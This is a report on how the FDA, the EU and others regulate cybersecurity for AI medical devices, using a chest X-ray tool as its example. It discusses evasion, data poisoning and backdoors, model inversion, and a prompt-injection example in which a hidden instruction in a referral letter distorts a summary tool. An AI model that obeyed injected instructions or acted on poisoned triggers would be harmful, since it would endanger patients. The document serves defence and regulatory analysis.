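Manufacturers normally have to report uncontrolled risks to the FDA. The agency doesn't intend to enforce this requirement if nobody has died or suffered serious harm and the company warns customers within 30 days, distributes a fix within 60, and belongs to a group that shares information about threats. Sixty days could be very short if the fix meant retraining and retesting a model. The FDA sometimes accepts a protective measure outside the device as a long-term solution, so the company might be able to secure the route that images take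 and leave the model as it is.

The 2016 guidance excludes the loss of confidential information from "patient harm", so privacy attacks such as model inversion and membership inference would normally count as controlled risks, however well they worked. The FDA still recommends protecting the data, and privacy laws may require it.

### Rating the six threats to the X-ray tool

The table applies this approach to the six threats from the previous section. **All the ratings are illustrative.** Each entry gives exploitability first, then severity. A risk counts as uncontrolled here if exploitability is medium or high and severity is serious or worse.

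| Threat | Before defences | Main defence | After defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware on the AI server | High, critical | Worklist program shows missing AI results | High, minor |
| Stolen service account | High, critical | AI server signs its results | Low, critical |
| Evasion | Medium, critical | X-ray machine signs each image | Low, critical |
| Backdoor | Low, critical | Records of who supplied and labelled each image | Low, critical |
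| Copied weights | Medium, no injury | Encryption of the weights | Low, no injury |
| Corrupted update | Medium, critical | AI server accepts only signed updates | Low, critical |

Most of the severity ratings are "critical" because a collapsed lung can become life-threatening while the patient waits, although most patients would be harmed less. The defences bring all four uncontrolled risks under control.

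The defence against ransomware makes an attack less dangerous, because radiologists know that the flags have stopped, but it doesn't make an attack harder. Better records probably make a backdoor harder to plant, but the backdoor's rating doesn't change because exploitability was already at the lowest of three levels.

Evasion and a corrupted update start with the same rating in the table, although a corrupted update could affect every hospital that uses the tool. Copied weights injure nobody directly, but they make evasion easier, so a company that assessed each row separately would undervalue encryption.

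### Scoring altered X-rays with CVSS

For finer distinctions, a manufacturer can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the FDA's 2016 guidance gives as an example. CVSS scores a weakness from 0 to 10. According to FIRST, the base score reflects qualities of the weakness that stay the same over time and in every setting. Analysts can then adjust the score for things that change, such as whether a fix exists, and for conditions at a particular site.

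The analyst makes eight choices to score altered X-rays. Seven have a numerical weight in version 3.1 of the system, and the eighth determines which formula to use.

| Factor | Choice for altered X-rays | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Adjacent: the attacker must be on the local network | 0.62 |
| Attack complexity | High: the attacker must get between two systems | 0.44 |
| Privileges required | Low: the attacker needs an ordinary account | 0.62 |
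| User interaction | None: nobody else has to do anything | 0.85 |
| Scope | Unchanged: the effects stay within one component | – |
| Confidentiality impact | None | 0 |
| Integrity impact | High: the attacker can make serious changes to data | 0.56 |
| Availability impact | None | 0 |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formulas. When the scope is unchanged, they are:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0)] = 3.60

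exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.18

The sum is 4.78, which rounds up to **4.8**. This is in the "medium" band, which runs from 4.0 to 6.9.

Neither formula includes harm to the patient. The score would still be 4.8 if the same attack made a different tool miss lung cancer, or if the radiologist found the disease a minute later. "High" integrity impact describes what the attacker can do to the data, and the analyst can choose it without knowing what a doctor uses the data for.

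The formulas also weight reading data the same as changing it. An intruder who could only view the X-rays would have a confidentiality impact of 0.56 and an integrity impact of 0, which again gives a score of 4.8. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* uses the example of a flaw that anyone can exploit over a network, without an account, to read confidential data. By the same formulas, that flaw scores 7.5, compared with 4.8 for an attack that could hide a collapsed lung.

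An analyst can adjust the score for whether a working method of attack exists, but the score would fall only from 4.8 to 4.4 if none existed.

### MITRE's rubric for medical devices

MITRE tried to adapt CVSS to medicine under a contract with the FDA. Coley and Chase (2019), in *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*, point out that CVSS's developers designed it for office computer systems, so it doesn't reflect clinical conditions or possible harm to patients. Their rubric guides analysts through each factor with a series of questions, such as whether an attacker could change data used for diagnosis or delay treatment. Some answers carry a warning that the manufacturer may need to analyse the danger to patients.

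The rubric would raise the score for altered X-rays. Hospitals generally send images using ordinary internet protocols, and Coley and Chase classify such connections as "network" rather than "adjacent", even behind a firewall. That raises the score from 4.8 to 5.3. If the X-rays travel unencrypted with patients' names attached, the attacker can also read personal data, which raises the score to 6.8. If the attacker can also stop the images from arriving, the score reaches 7.5, or "high".

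The attack on the model is the same at every step. The score rises because Coley and Chase ask analysts to rate the underlying weakness, here an unprotected connection, and not just the attack described. This is sensible for deciding whether to protect the connection, but the final score mostly reflects what an intruder could do in a hospital without any AI.

The rubric also requires analysts to assume that the attacker has "full knowledge" of the product and can get any automated attack tool. If that knowledge includes the model's weights, the analyst has to assume a white-box attack. Finlayson and colleagues' attack on a chest X-ray model worked better with the weights than without them. Neither that difference nor the work of finding a change that fools the model would affect the score.

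Under the rubric, analysts assume the worst case for any question they can't answer. If an analyst is sure that the attacker can alter images but answers "unknown" for the attack vector, complexity, privileges, user interaction and scope, the score rises from the original 4.8 to 8.6. A cautious company might want this, but the increase would reflect missing information rather than an easier attack.

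Most importantly, the warnings about patients don't change the score. Two weaknesses can both score 7.5 even if one carries several warnings and the other has none, so a manager who sees only the scores won't know which could injure someone. Coley and Chase also acknowledge that the system doesn't count how many patients an attack could affect.

CVSS version 4.0 now includes a safety rating. CERT/CC's *Safety* lists its main values as "present" and "negligible", based on categories from an industrial safety standard. "Present" covers everything from a major injury to several deaths. Analysts can also mark an impact as a safety matter if it could predictably injure someone, according to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*. An analyst can therefore record that altered X-rays could hurt a patient, but would need a scale like the FDA's to describe how badly.

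### How much assessors disagree

The FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification* explains why the agency approved the rubric for use with devices on the market. It compares how two official US sources, a national vulnerability database and a government cybersecurity team, had scored the same medical device flaws without the rubric. The two sources matched on every factor for only about 37% of the flaws and differed on two or more factors for about 40%. They agreed on user interaction 95% of the time but on confidentiality impact only 66%.

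MITRE then tested the rubric with four manufacturers, using seven real weaknesses and seven invented ones. The FDA's summary lists new scores for six weaknesses that the companies had already rated. Three stayed in the same band, two moved down and one moved up. The one that moved up originally had the same ratings as the altered X-rays, except that the attacker needed no account. Its score rose from 5.3 to 8 after the company considered effects it had overlooked on data.

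In another test, two teams from the same manufacturer independently scored the same weaknesses. In all three cases that the FDA lists, the teams' scores fell in the same band, though they differed by up to 0.8 points. The FDA considered this good consistency compared with that between the two official sources. But colleagues who know the same product should agree more often than two separate organisations, with or without a rubric. It would have been fairer to give the rubric to both official sources.

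The FDA described the data as "relatively 'thin'". It also warned that CVSS turns rankings such as "low" and "high" into numbers that only look like measurements, so an attack scored 5.3 is not necessarily 10% worse than one scored 4.8.

Disagreement over a score is less of a problem if people can see the reason for it. The FDA requires users of the rubric to publish the individual ratings along with the score. A hospital that disagrees with a score of 4.8 can then see that the manufacturer assumed an attacker on the local network, and explain why its own network is different.

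### Software flaws and trained models

CVSS fits ordinary software flaws better than weaknesses in a trained model. A typical flaw is a mistake in particular versions of a program, and a patch can remove it. A model's sensitivity to small changes in its input comes from how it learned the task, and retraining may reduce this sensitivity without eliminating it. An analyst rating this sensitivity may therefore have no corrected version of the model for comparison.

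Attacks on models also tend to succeed only some of the time. Elnawawy and colleagues tested a model with false glucose readings, and the attack succeeded far more often for some patients than for others. CVSS can describe such differences only by rating an attack's complexity as "low" or "high".

Privacy attacks are even harder to rate this way. For patients' personal data, Coley and Chase allow only "high" or "none", because they reason that a privacy breach either happened or didn't. The attack on Llemr, the model for answering questions about health records, did only slightly better than guessing. "None" would be slightly wrong, but "high" would rate this tiny leak the same as a stolen database.

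An evasion attack usually takes several steps, from entering the network to fooling the model. CVSS scores each weakness separately, and the FDA considers the rubric unsuitable for attacks that combine several weaknesses. A manufacturer can therefore use the scores only for individual steps, and needs something like an attack tree to map the whole route.

### Does it matter how often attacks happen?

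Ransomware has disrupted hospitals many times, but evasion attacks have no confirmed victims. A company that rates threats only by exploitability and severity can give both the same priority, particularly if it assumes the worst when unsure. It might then spend its security budget on making a model resistant to tiny input changes before it has a reliable way to restore a crashed server.

The FDA reasons that a fault's past frequency can mislead when someone is looking for weaknesses on purpose. Suppose the X-ray software crashes on one unusual kind of image file, which appears by accident once in 100,000 X-rays. A hospital that takes 50,000 X-rays a year would see one crash every two years, and the manufacturer could reasonably leave the fault alone. But an attacker who discovered the fault could send such a file every minute.

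Attackers also respond to defences. If a manufacturer fixes only the weaknesses that criminals have used before, they can switch to a weakness it left unfixed. This is a good reason not to dismiss evasion, but it doesn't make evasion as urgent as ransomware, because criminals will probably keep using ransomware as long as it makes them money.

The FDA also expects attacks to become easier during a device's life. If a security tester can exploit a weakness before release, criminals are more likely to be able to do so years later. For example, faking a convincing medical image took expertise in machine learning in 2019, but by 2026 researchers could do it with ChatGPT. A manufacturer that rated forgery as difficult in 2019 would need a different rating now. The FDA's argument still depends on a forecast, so it doesn't fully avoid prediction.

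The FDA uses past attacks only to raise a threat's priority. It recommends that manufacturers design out every flaw in CISA's catalogue of weaknesses that attackers have already exploited. It doesn't let them dismiss a weakness because nobody has exploited it yet, which is reasonable for attacks on AI models. A manufacturer can still start by fixing the weaknesses that attackers already use, as long as it doesn't treat the others as harmless.

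The FDA objects when companies use scores to show that a new device is secure enough. Some companies had put the rubric's scores in their applications, in tables listing each threat's risk before and after a defence. The FDA compared this to claiming "non-inferiority to doing nothing" and said it could distract reviewers from whether the whole design was adequate. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA still asks companies to explain how they score risks before and after defences. The table for the X-ray tool has the same limitation, because every final rating in it is based on the assumption that the defence works. Only a test could show whether the AI server rejects an X-ray with a missing or invalid signature.

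## What must manufacturers show regulators about attacks on the AI?

US law requires makers of most connected medical devices to show that they can find and fix security flaws, but it doesn't mention attacks on AI. The FDA names those attacks in nonbinding draft guidance, and its reviewers reportedly ask about them already. European Union law names poisoning and evasion, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that law for medical devices and then largely exempting them.

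### What US law requires

Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect on March 29, 2023. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software that the manufacturer has validated, installed or authorised. These devices can also connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The chest X-ray tool meets all three conditions.

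In its February 2026 guidance, the FDA interprets the second condition to cover every device that could connect to the internet by any means, even if the manufacturer never intended it to. A USB port is enough, because a technician might plug something into it during servicing.

A company that applies to sell a cyber device must give the FDA:

- a plan to monitor, identify and fix security flaws after release, including a procedure for disclosing flaws that the company or outside researchers find
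- evidence of processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure
- a software bill of materials, which is a list of all the commercial, open-source and other software components in the device

The company must also supply patches. It can fix most unacceptable flaws on a regular schedule that it justifies to the FDA, but it must fix critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.

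These duties fit ordinary software better than trained models. If someone finds a flaw in an image-reading library, the manufacturer can check the bill of materials to see whether the X-ray tool uses it, then install the corrected version. The bill of materials doesn't have to list the hospitals that supplied training images or the people who labelled them, so it wouldn't help trace poisoned data. And if a researcher shows that tiny changes to an image can fool the model, there may be no corrected version to install. The manufacturer would then have to decide whether the weakness is acceptable, which it might be if the X-ray machine signs its images.

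Section 524B applies when a company submits a device to the FDA. A device authorised before March 2023 is affected only if the company later makes a change that needs a new submission.

### What the FDA recommends

The February 2026 guidance explains how a company can meet these requirements. When the FDA writes "should" in such a document, it is giving advice. A company can use another approach that satisfies the law, but it still has to convince the FDA that its device is secure. In one of the agency's examples, software that sounds alarms at a nursing station lacks the encryption needed to block a newly discovered threat. If the company can't provide adequate data, the FDA would probably find that the software isn't substantially equivalent to the older product, and the company couldn't sell it through the 510(k) route.

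The FDA recommends that manufacturers submit a threat model, a security risk assessment based on exploitability rather than likelihood, a description of the security architecture, and test results. The amount of detail depends on the device's cybersecurity risk. A simple thermometer with no connections needs little documentation, while one that controls another device needs much more.

The FDA asks manufacturers to describe the architecture in at least four "views", each with diagrams and an explanation. The last column applies these views to the chest X-ray tool.

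| View | What it describes | Example for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Global system | The device and everything it connects to | The route from the X-ray machine through the PACS to the AI server, and the manufacturer's update server |
| Multi-patient harm | Defences against an attack that could harm many patients | How the company would stop a corrupted set of weights from reaching every customer |
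| Updates and patches | The whole path that an update takes | How new weights reach a hospital, including over networks the company doesn't control |
| Security use cases | Functions where a break-in could make the device unsafe or ineffective | Receiving an X-ray and returning a result |

The multi-patient harm view addresses a danger that few specialists mentioned in Thompson and colleagues' interviews.

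The recommended tests include checks that each defence works, scans for known flaws, fuzz testing and penetration testing. In fuzz testing, a program sends the device many malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether it crashes or malfunctions. In penetration testing, security specialists try to break into the device. The FDA asks who the testers were, how independent they were of the device's developers, how long they spent and what they found. If an outside company did the testing, the FDA also asks for its original report.

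Fuzz testing probably wouldn't reveal a weakness to evasion. An X-ray altered by two brightness steps per pixel is still a valid file, and the software processes it normally. To test for evasion, the specialists would have to search for changes that make the model give the wrong answer, as Finlayson and colleagues did.

### Planning for a hostile hospital network

The FDA describes hospital networks as "inherently hostile" and advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls the network and can alter, drop or replay data. A manufacturer that follows this advice can't use the hospital's firewall as a reason to dismiss an attack.

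An attacker who can alter data could change the pixels of an X-ray before it reached the chest X-ray tool's model. One who can drop data could stop the X-ray from arriving, so the tool would not flag the patient. One who can replay data could send the AI server an old X-ray of a healthy chest in place of the new one.

One defence won't stop all three attacks. A digital signature from the X-ray machine would reveal altered pixels, but an old X-ray sent again would still have a valid signature, so the server would also have to check that the signed examination number was new and belonged to the right patient. If an X-ray never arrived, there would be no signature to check, so the worklist program would have to show that a result was missing.

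Under this assumption, the attacker already has access that most outsiders would struggle to get, which makes evasion harder to dismiss. The attacker isn't assumed to have the model's weights, so a manufacturer can still argue that finding a change that fools the model would be difficult. But the weights are on a server connected to the same network, so the manufacturer would need to explain how it protects them.

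### The seven AI risks in the draft guidance

In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA gives seven examples of AI risks that an attacker could cause or exploit. It also suggests safeguards, but doesn't match them neatly to the risks.

| Risk | What an attacker could do | Suggested safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Add fake or maliciously altered data | Check and clean the data, look for anomalies, use adversarial training |
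| Model inversion or stealing | Infer details from a model or copy it | None listed separately |
| Evasion | Alter inputs so that the model misclassifies them | Adversarial training, strict input checks |
| Data leakage | Get at sensitive data used to train or run the model | Access controls, encryption, removal of identifying details |
| Overfitting | Make a model fit its training data too closely, so that it copes badly with altered patient data | Differential privacy, joint training on private data, data authentication, watermarks, monitoring |
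| Model bias | Create or worsen bias, for example by manipulating training data | The same as for overfitting |
| Performance drift | Gradually shift the data so that accuracy falls | None listed separately, though monitoring would help |

Overfitting, bias and drift usually happen without an attacker. Including them in the list makes some sense, because a manufacturer may already test for them, and those tests would also reveal some deliberate damage. But it makes the list less useful for working out who might attack a device and how.

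Some of the safeguards have obvious limits. The FDA suggests cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints), which would reveal whether someone altered a training image after the manufacturer received it, but not whether a dishonest hospital employee altered it before sending it. Watermarks hidden in a model can help prove who owns it, but they don't reduce its bias. Secure multi-party computation lets hospitals train a model together while keeping their images hidden from each other, which could make poisoned images harder to find.

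Adversarial training is mainly a defence against evasion. The developer chooses the model's weights, w, to make this quantity as small as possible:

average over the training images of: max L(f(x + d), y), where ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here x is an X-ray, y is its correct label, and L measures the model's error. For each X-ray, the computer searches for the small change d that increases the error most. It then adjusts the weights so the model gives the right answer despite that change. This makes the model more resistant to changes up to size e, but an attacker might still succeed with a larger change or a different kind of change.

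Adversarial training can also make the model less accurate on ordinary images, because a model that learns to ignore faint patterns may miss faint signs of disease. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they handle this trade-off. Suppose adversarial training lowered the X-ray tool's detection rate from 93% to 90%. At a hospital with 200 cases of pneumothorax a year, the tool would miss six more of them, even if nobody ever attacked it. The manufacturer would have to argue that the protection justified the extra misses, or instead protect the route that images take to the tool.

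The other suggested defence against evasion is to check that inputs match expected patterns. This could catch a file of the wrong size or a photograph sent instead of an X-ray, but probably not a change too small to see.

Under the draft, companies should add AI threats to their threat models and risk assessments, include them in at least one security use case, and explain why their security tests suit the model. Those tests should include at least fuzz testing and penetration testing. The draft doesn't set a pass mark, such as the share of altered images that a model must classify correctly.

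Other parts of the draft could help expose an attack. The FDA asks companies that start from a ready-made model to explain where they got it and what data its developer used, which could reveal a risky supplier. It also asks for results by patient subgroup, which might reveal poisoning aimed at one group if the test included enough of those patients.

Monitoring after release could help too, but the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission unless the rules for that type of device call for one. Nearly all authorised AI devices went through the 510(k) process.

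### Retraining

Under the February 2026 guidance, a company submitting a modified device can provide less security documentation if the change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. One of the FDA's examples is an algorithm change that leaves the software's structure and connections the same. Retraining the X-ray tool on a year of new images seems to fit. The company could then refer to its earlier plan for handling flaws, list any critical flaws and provide the bill of materials.

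But retraining also gives attackers a chance to poison a locked model. The draft on AI devices treats training data as a possible target, so a reviewer could reasonably ask who supplied the new images. The FDA also intends to consider known security concerns for any type of change. If the company had an authorised change control plan that covered retraining, it would not need to make a new submission, so the reviewer would have to ask about the source of the images when assessing the plan.

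### When will the AI guidance be final?

The AI guidance was still a draft at the start of October 2026. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said in April that the centre planned to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive (2026), but she apparently gave no date. Separately, she told her audience to look for "some initial thoughts" on generative AI towards the end of the year.

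Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that on October 1 the FDA put the final version of the guidance among its top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The list states goals, and one of its seven planned final documents was left over from the previous year. The final version could also change the seven risks or the suggested safeguards.

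The guidance wouldn't be legally binding even if the FDA finalized it. Section 524B allows the FDA to make some of its recommendations binding through a formal regulation, but Congress didn't require the agency to write one.

### What the generative AI paper adds

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose any change in policy, according to the agency's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

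The main addition on security in the FDA's discussion paper is a proposed test for prompt injection. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes ten areas in which manufacturers might have to test a device. One is whether the device stays within its intended purpose when someone uses hostile prompts, hidden instructions or emotional pressure, or slowly steers a long conversation off course. A device can also fail by refusing too much, so a company cannot pass simply by making its chatbot reject most questions.

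For devices that carry out tasks on their own, the FDA is also considering tests of whether they wait for human approval before doing something irreversible. Waiting for approval could limit the harm from a hidden instruction. For instance, a summary tool that read a malicious sentence in a referral letter might still write a misleading summary, but it couldn't cancel the patient's appointment without a staff member's approval.

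Manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished device, even if they had built it on another developer's model. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to changes in such a model, for example through contracts or technical controls. This matters for security because an update could make a device follow hidden instructions it had previously ignored. Model developers could also give the FDA confidential information about their models, which manufacturers could cite in their own submissions. But this would be voluntary, and developers may have little reason to take part.

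The paper's most consequential idea may be to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this and had previously proposed something similar to the agency. The argument is fairly good for ordinary errors, because tests before release can't cover everything patients will say to a chatbot.

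Monitoring is weaker against attacks. One proposal is for clinicians to review a sample of the answers the device gives in actual use. If they checked a random 1% of answers and an attacker had corrupted 20, they would have about an 18% chance of seeing even one of the corrupted answers. If they did see one, they might take it for an ordinary mistake.

Some of this may already apply to devices on sale. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model for conversation and fixed rules for the medical part. This seems to conflict with Mesko's statement that no device on the FDA's list uses a large language model. UpDoc may be missing from the list, or Mesko may not have counted a model that only handles the conversation. An injected instruction might change what the patient hears from a device like this, but it shouldn't be able to change the fixed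 rules.

### How review works in practice

Reviewers apparently haven't waited for the final AI guidance. The law firm Hogan Lovells noticed a "dramatic increase" in questions about AI security after the draft guidance and AAMI's CR515 came out. The questions cover how companies manage and control data, how they guard against poisoning, and who can access personal information.

According to the firm, companies with offline products, such as those with only a USB port, were often surprised by how detailed the questions were. Some questions were about products for which the FDA hadn't previously asked for any cybersecurity documents. The questions fit the FDA's broad definition of a cyber device, but a company that considered its product offline might not have prepared a threat model.

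This is the firm's impression of its own work, with no count of questions or submissions. Its clients may be unusual, since companies that receive difficult questions are more likely to hire a lawyer. There is also no public count of AI devices that the FDA has turned down over evasion or poisoning. The firm's report is reasonable evidence that some reviewers ask about these attacks, but it doesn't show how often they ask or which answers they accept.

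A company can reduce the uncertainty by asking the FDA for feedback before it submits a device. For example, the X-ray tool's manufacturer could ask whether signed images are enough protection against evasion or the agency also expects tests with altered images.

### The Illumina settlement

The best-known recent case over device cybersecurity concerned Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, and didn't involve AI or section 524B. In July 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold federal agencies machines with security weaknesses. The government alleged that Illumina had lacked an adequate security programme for its products and had falsely claimed that its software met recognised cybersecurity standards. The settlement didn't decide whether the company was liable.

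A former employee had brought the case under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. The government argued that Illumina's requests for payment were false because its products weren't as secure as the company had claimed. That argument didn't depend on whether anyone had broken into a machine.

The same reasoning could apply to an AI device. If a manufacturer told a federal hospital that it had tested its model against evasion when it hadn't, the claim would be false even if the hospital never suffered an attack. A company that openly described the weakness would be in a much better position.

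### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is binding and covers ordinary cybersecurity. Annex I requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account. They must also specify the minimum security measures a hospital needs to run the software, including protection against unauthorised access. The regulation doesn't mention evasion, poisoning or inversion attacks.

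MDCG 2019-16 explains how to meet these duties. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group first published this guidance in 2019, and it isn't legally binding. Like the FDA, the group recommends security risk management throughout a device's life and lists fuzz testing and penetration testing among the possible methods. It also says manufacturers share responsibility for security with hospitals and other users.

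The AI Act of 2024 is much more specific about attacks on models. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

- poisoning of the training data
- poisoning of ready-made components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err (evasion)
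- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

An AI device is high-risk under the Act if an independent body must assess it before sale. The chest X-ray tool would qualify, because the device rules require this assessment for software that provides information for diagnosis. But the Act's phrase "where appropriate" leaves room for judgement, so the manufacturer of a locked model might reasonably do less about poisoning after release than the manufacturer of one that keeps learning.

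It is less certain whether and when these requirements will apply directly to medical devices. The original Act would have applied them from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying this to August 2, 2028 at the latest. A month later, it separately proposed revising the device rules and moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements, including Article 15, don't apply directly. The Commission could then add similar requirements through the device rules.

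Both proposals needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, which could change them, so a manufacturer should check the current text of the Act before relying on the 2027 date. Even if Article 15 never applied directly to its device, the manufacturer would still have to meet the security duties in the Medical Device Regulation.

### Britain and international guidance

Great Britain still regulates devices under rules from 2002, which follow older EU directives and contain no explicit duty to protect a model from attack. The MHRA has planned since 2022 to set clearer cybersecurity requirements for software and AI. The government has accepted the national commission's 44 recommendations, which could lead to further changes, but this acceptance doesn't create a legal duty.

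Regulators also coordinate through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The FDA says its advice is generally in line with, or goes further than, the forum's 2020 principles on device cybersecurity. The forum's documents, including the 2026 draft N93, bind manufacturers only if a national regulator or legislature turns them into law.

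## Do the regulators' demands match the danger?

Signed images and access limits are easy to justify because they also stop ordinary break-ins. It is much harder to justify a defence that makes a model less accurate for every patient to block an attack nobody has confirmed in a clinic. But the lack of confirmed attacks is a weaker argument than it was a year ago, because AI systems can now break into well-defended test networks cheaply.

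### What the industry objects to

The argument that regulators ask too much starts with the incident record. Ransomware regularly disrupts hospitals, while evasion (altering an image to fool a model) has no confirmed victims, and most attackers have easier ways to make money. An engineer who spends a month searching for such alterations can't spend it on patches or backups. The burden is probably heaviest for small companies, because a threat model takes about as long to write for a product used in five hospitals as for one used in 500.

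*Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that the FDA received 46 comments on its January 2025 draft guidance. The trade associations AdvaMed and MDMA both wanted extensive revisions, and MDMA asked for a new draft with another round of comments. AdvaMed warned that a uniform approach could impose "excessive burdens" on makers of simpler, lower-risk products. Both groups proposed limiting the guidance to deep learning and leaving simpler models, such as linear regression and decision trees, to the FDA's older software guidance.

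That would be a poor way to sort devices by security risk. Complexity does matter for evasion, since an attacker can hide a change among an X-ray's 250,000 pixels but not among a dosing formula's eight inputs. But a warfarin formula still helped Fredrikson and colleagues guess a patient's gene variant, and the false glucose readings described earlier would probably have fooled a program with no AI. A wrong result from a simple insulin calculator can kill someone, while one from a deep-learning tool that sorts a reading list usually causes a delay at worst. It makes more sense to sort devices by how much harm a wrong result could do and how easily someone could reach the input.

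MDMA also called the draft's cybersecurity section "redundant" with the FDA's general guidance and said standards bodies were still working on the definitions. It was right about the definitions, since AAMI didn't publish CR515 until eleven weeks after comments closed. But the section is only partly redundant. The general guidance already covers encryption, access controls and logs, but a company could run the usual fuzz tests without checking whether an altered X-ray could fool its model.

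The Consumer Technology Association (2025), 80% of whose members are small businesses and startups, asked for oversight "proportionate to the level of risk" and wanted the FDA to focus less on transparency about training data and more on real-world performance tests. That change may be sensible for ordinary errors, but it would weaken one of the few useful defences against data poisoning, because a model with a backdoor performs normally until the trigger appears. The association didn't discuss poisoning or any other attack in its letter.

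AdvaMed's *AI Principles* (2024) addresses the security of AI more directly. It asks developers to ensure the security and integrity of data, and adds that users "also must protect AI-enabled systems against cybersecurity threats". A hospital can reasonably be expected to limit accounts and read its logs, but it can't retrain a model or make an AI server check signatures. Many hospitals are also short of money for security, and *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis* (Geller, 2026) lists funding constraints among the causes of serious hacking risks in healthcare.

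Doctors' groups were less worried about the burden on companies. According to Eglovitch, the American Medical Association urged the FDA to move towards finalizing the draft, and the American College of Radiology noted that the draft encouraged monitoring after release but did not require it. Manufacturers seem to object less to ordinary security rules. They asked for only modest changes when the FDA proposed updating its general cybersecurity guidance in 2024 (Hayes, 2024, *Stakeholders request tweaks to FDA’s device cybersecurity guidance*).

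The same argument has continued over generative AI. In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) told the FDA that its expectations "should scale proportionately with a device's risk profile". The FDA had already described options for "risk-proportionate" monitoring when it asked for comments (FDA, 2026), so both sides accept the principle but disagree about how to measure the risk. The Chamber suggests judging risk along the whole path from a device's output to a clinical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. This approach also works well for attacks on a model, because evasion is most dangerous where no clinician checks the result.

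Web searches turn up no published figure for how much the AI security recommendations cost a manufacturer or how long they delay a product. The Consumer Technology Association gives none, and Hogan Lovells reports more questions from the FDA but doesn't say how much work they cause. A burden on small companies is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it publicly. Companies also have some freedom to choose cheaper defences, because the FDA's 2026 guidance doesn't require specific technical measures (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, 2026).

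### What a defence can cost in accuracy

Researchers have measured one cost, the accuracy that a model loses through adversarial training. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained models on five sets of medical images. They compared ordinary training with a method that makes this quantity as small as possible:

error on the original image + 5 × difference between the model's answers for the original and altered images

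The alteration could change each pixel by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255. The number 5 sets the balance between accuracy and resistance, and a smaller number would give accuracy more weight.

The table gives results for two of the five sets. The percentages are averages across the categories in each set, so that common categories don't dominate. The degraded images had artificially added flaws such as blur, noise or poor contrast.

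| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, unaltered | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, degraded | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retina scans, unaltered | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retina scans, degraded | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Across all five sets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points. Under attack, the models trained this way got 57% to 74% of images right, while the ordinary models got almost none right.

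Another of the team's experiments helps explain the loss. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that a model misclassified it as a randomly chosen category, then gave it that label. A doctor would have seen ordinary images with the wrong labels. Yet a new model trained only on these images recognised pneumonia in unaltered chest X-rays with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The faint patterns that an attacker can manipulate therefore contain real information about disease.

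The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so the loss on full-size scans could be quite different. Researchers also disagree about how general the loss is. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) notes that such methods "usually sacrifice clean performance", while *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) reports no loss on several medical tasks and suggests training against small changes. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020), researchers used a collection of nearly 200,000 chest X-rays and trained a model to resist changes of up to 0.005, which is about one brightness step if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Attacks then reduced its accuracy only slightly. A manufacturer would have to measure the loss for its own product.

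For the chest X-ray tool, even a small loss of accuracy from adversarial training would be hard to justify by the protection it gives against attackers. In the earlier example, a fall in the detection rate from 93% to 90% meant six more misses a year at a hospital with 200 cases. An attack that made the tool miss every case for a month would cause about 16 extra misses. So even if adversarial training blocked such attacks completely, it would prevent more misses than it caused only if each hospital suffered one every two or three years, a rate far above anything in the incident record.

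Better results on poor-quality images might change this assessment, because blurred X-rays are much more common than attacks. But Mouton and colleagues didn't try simpler remedies, such as adding blurred images to the training set, which might bring much of the same benefit with fewer drawbacks.

### The cost of waiting for an attack

If a manufacturer waits for a confirmed attack before it acts, a patient may be injured first. Hospitals would probably miss many attacks on an AI model, so confirmation might come late or never.

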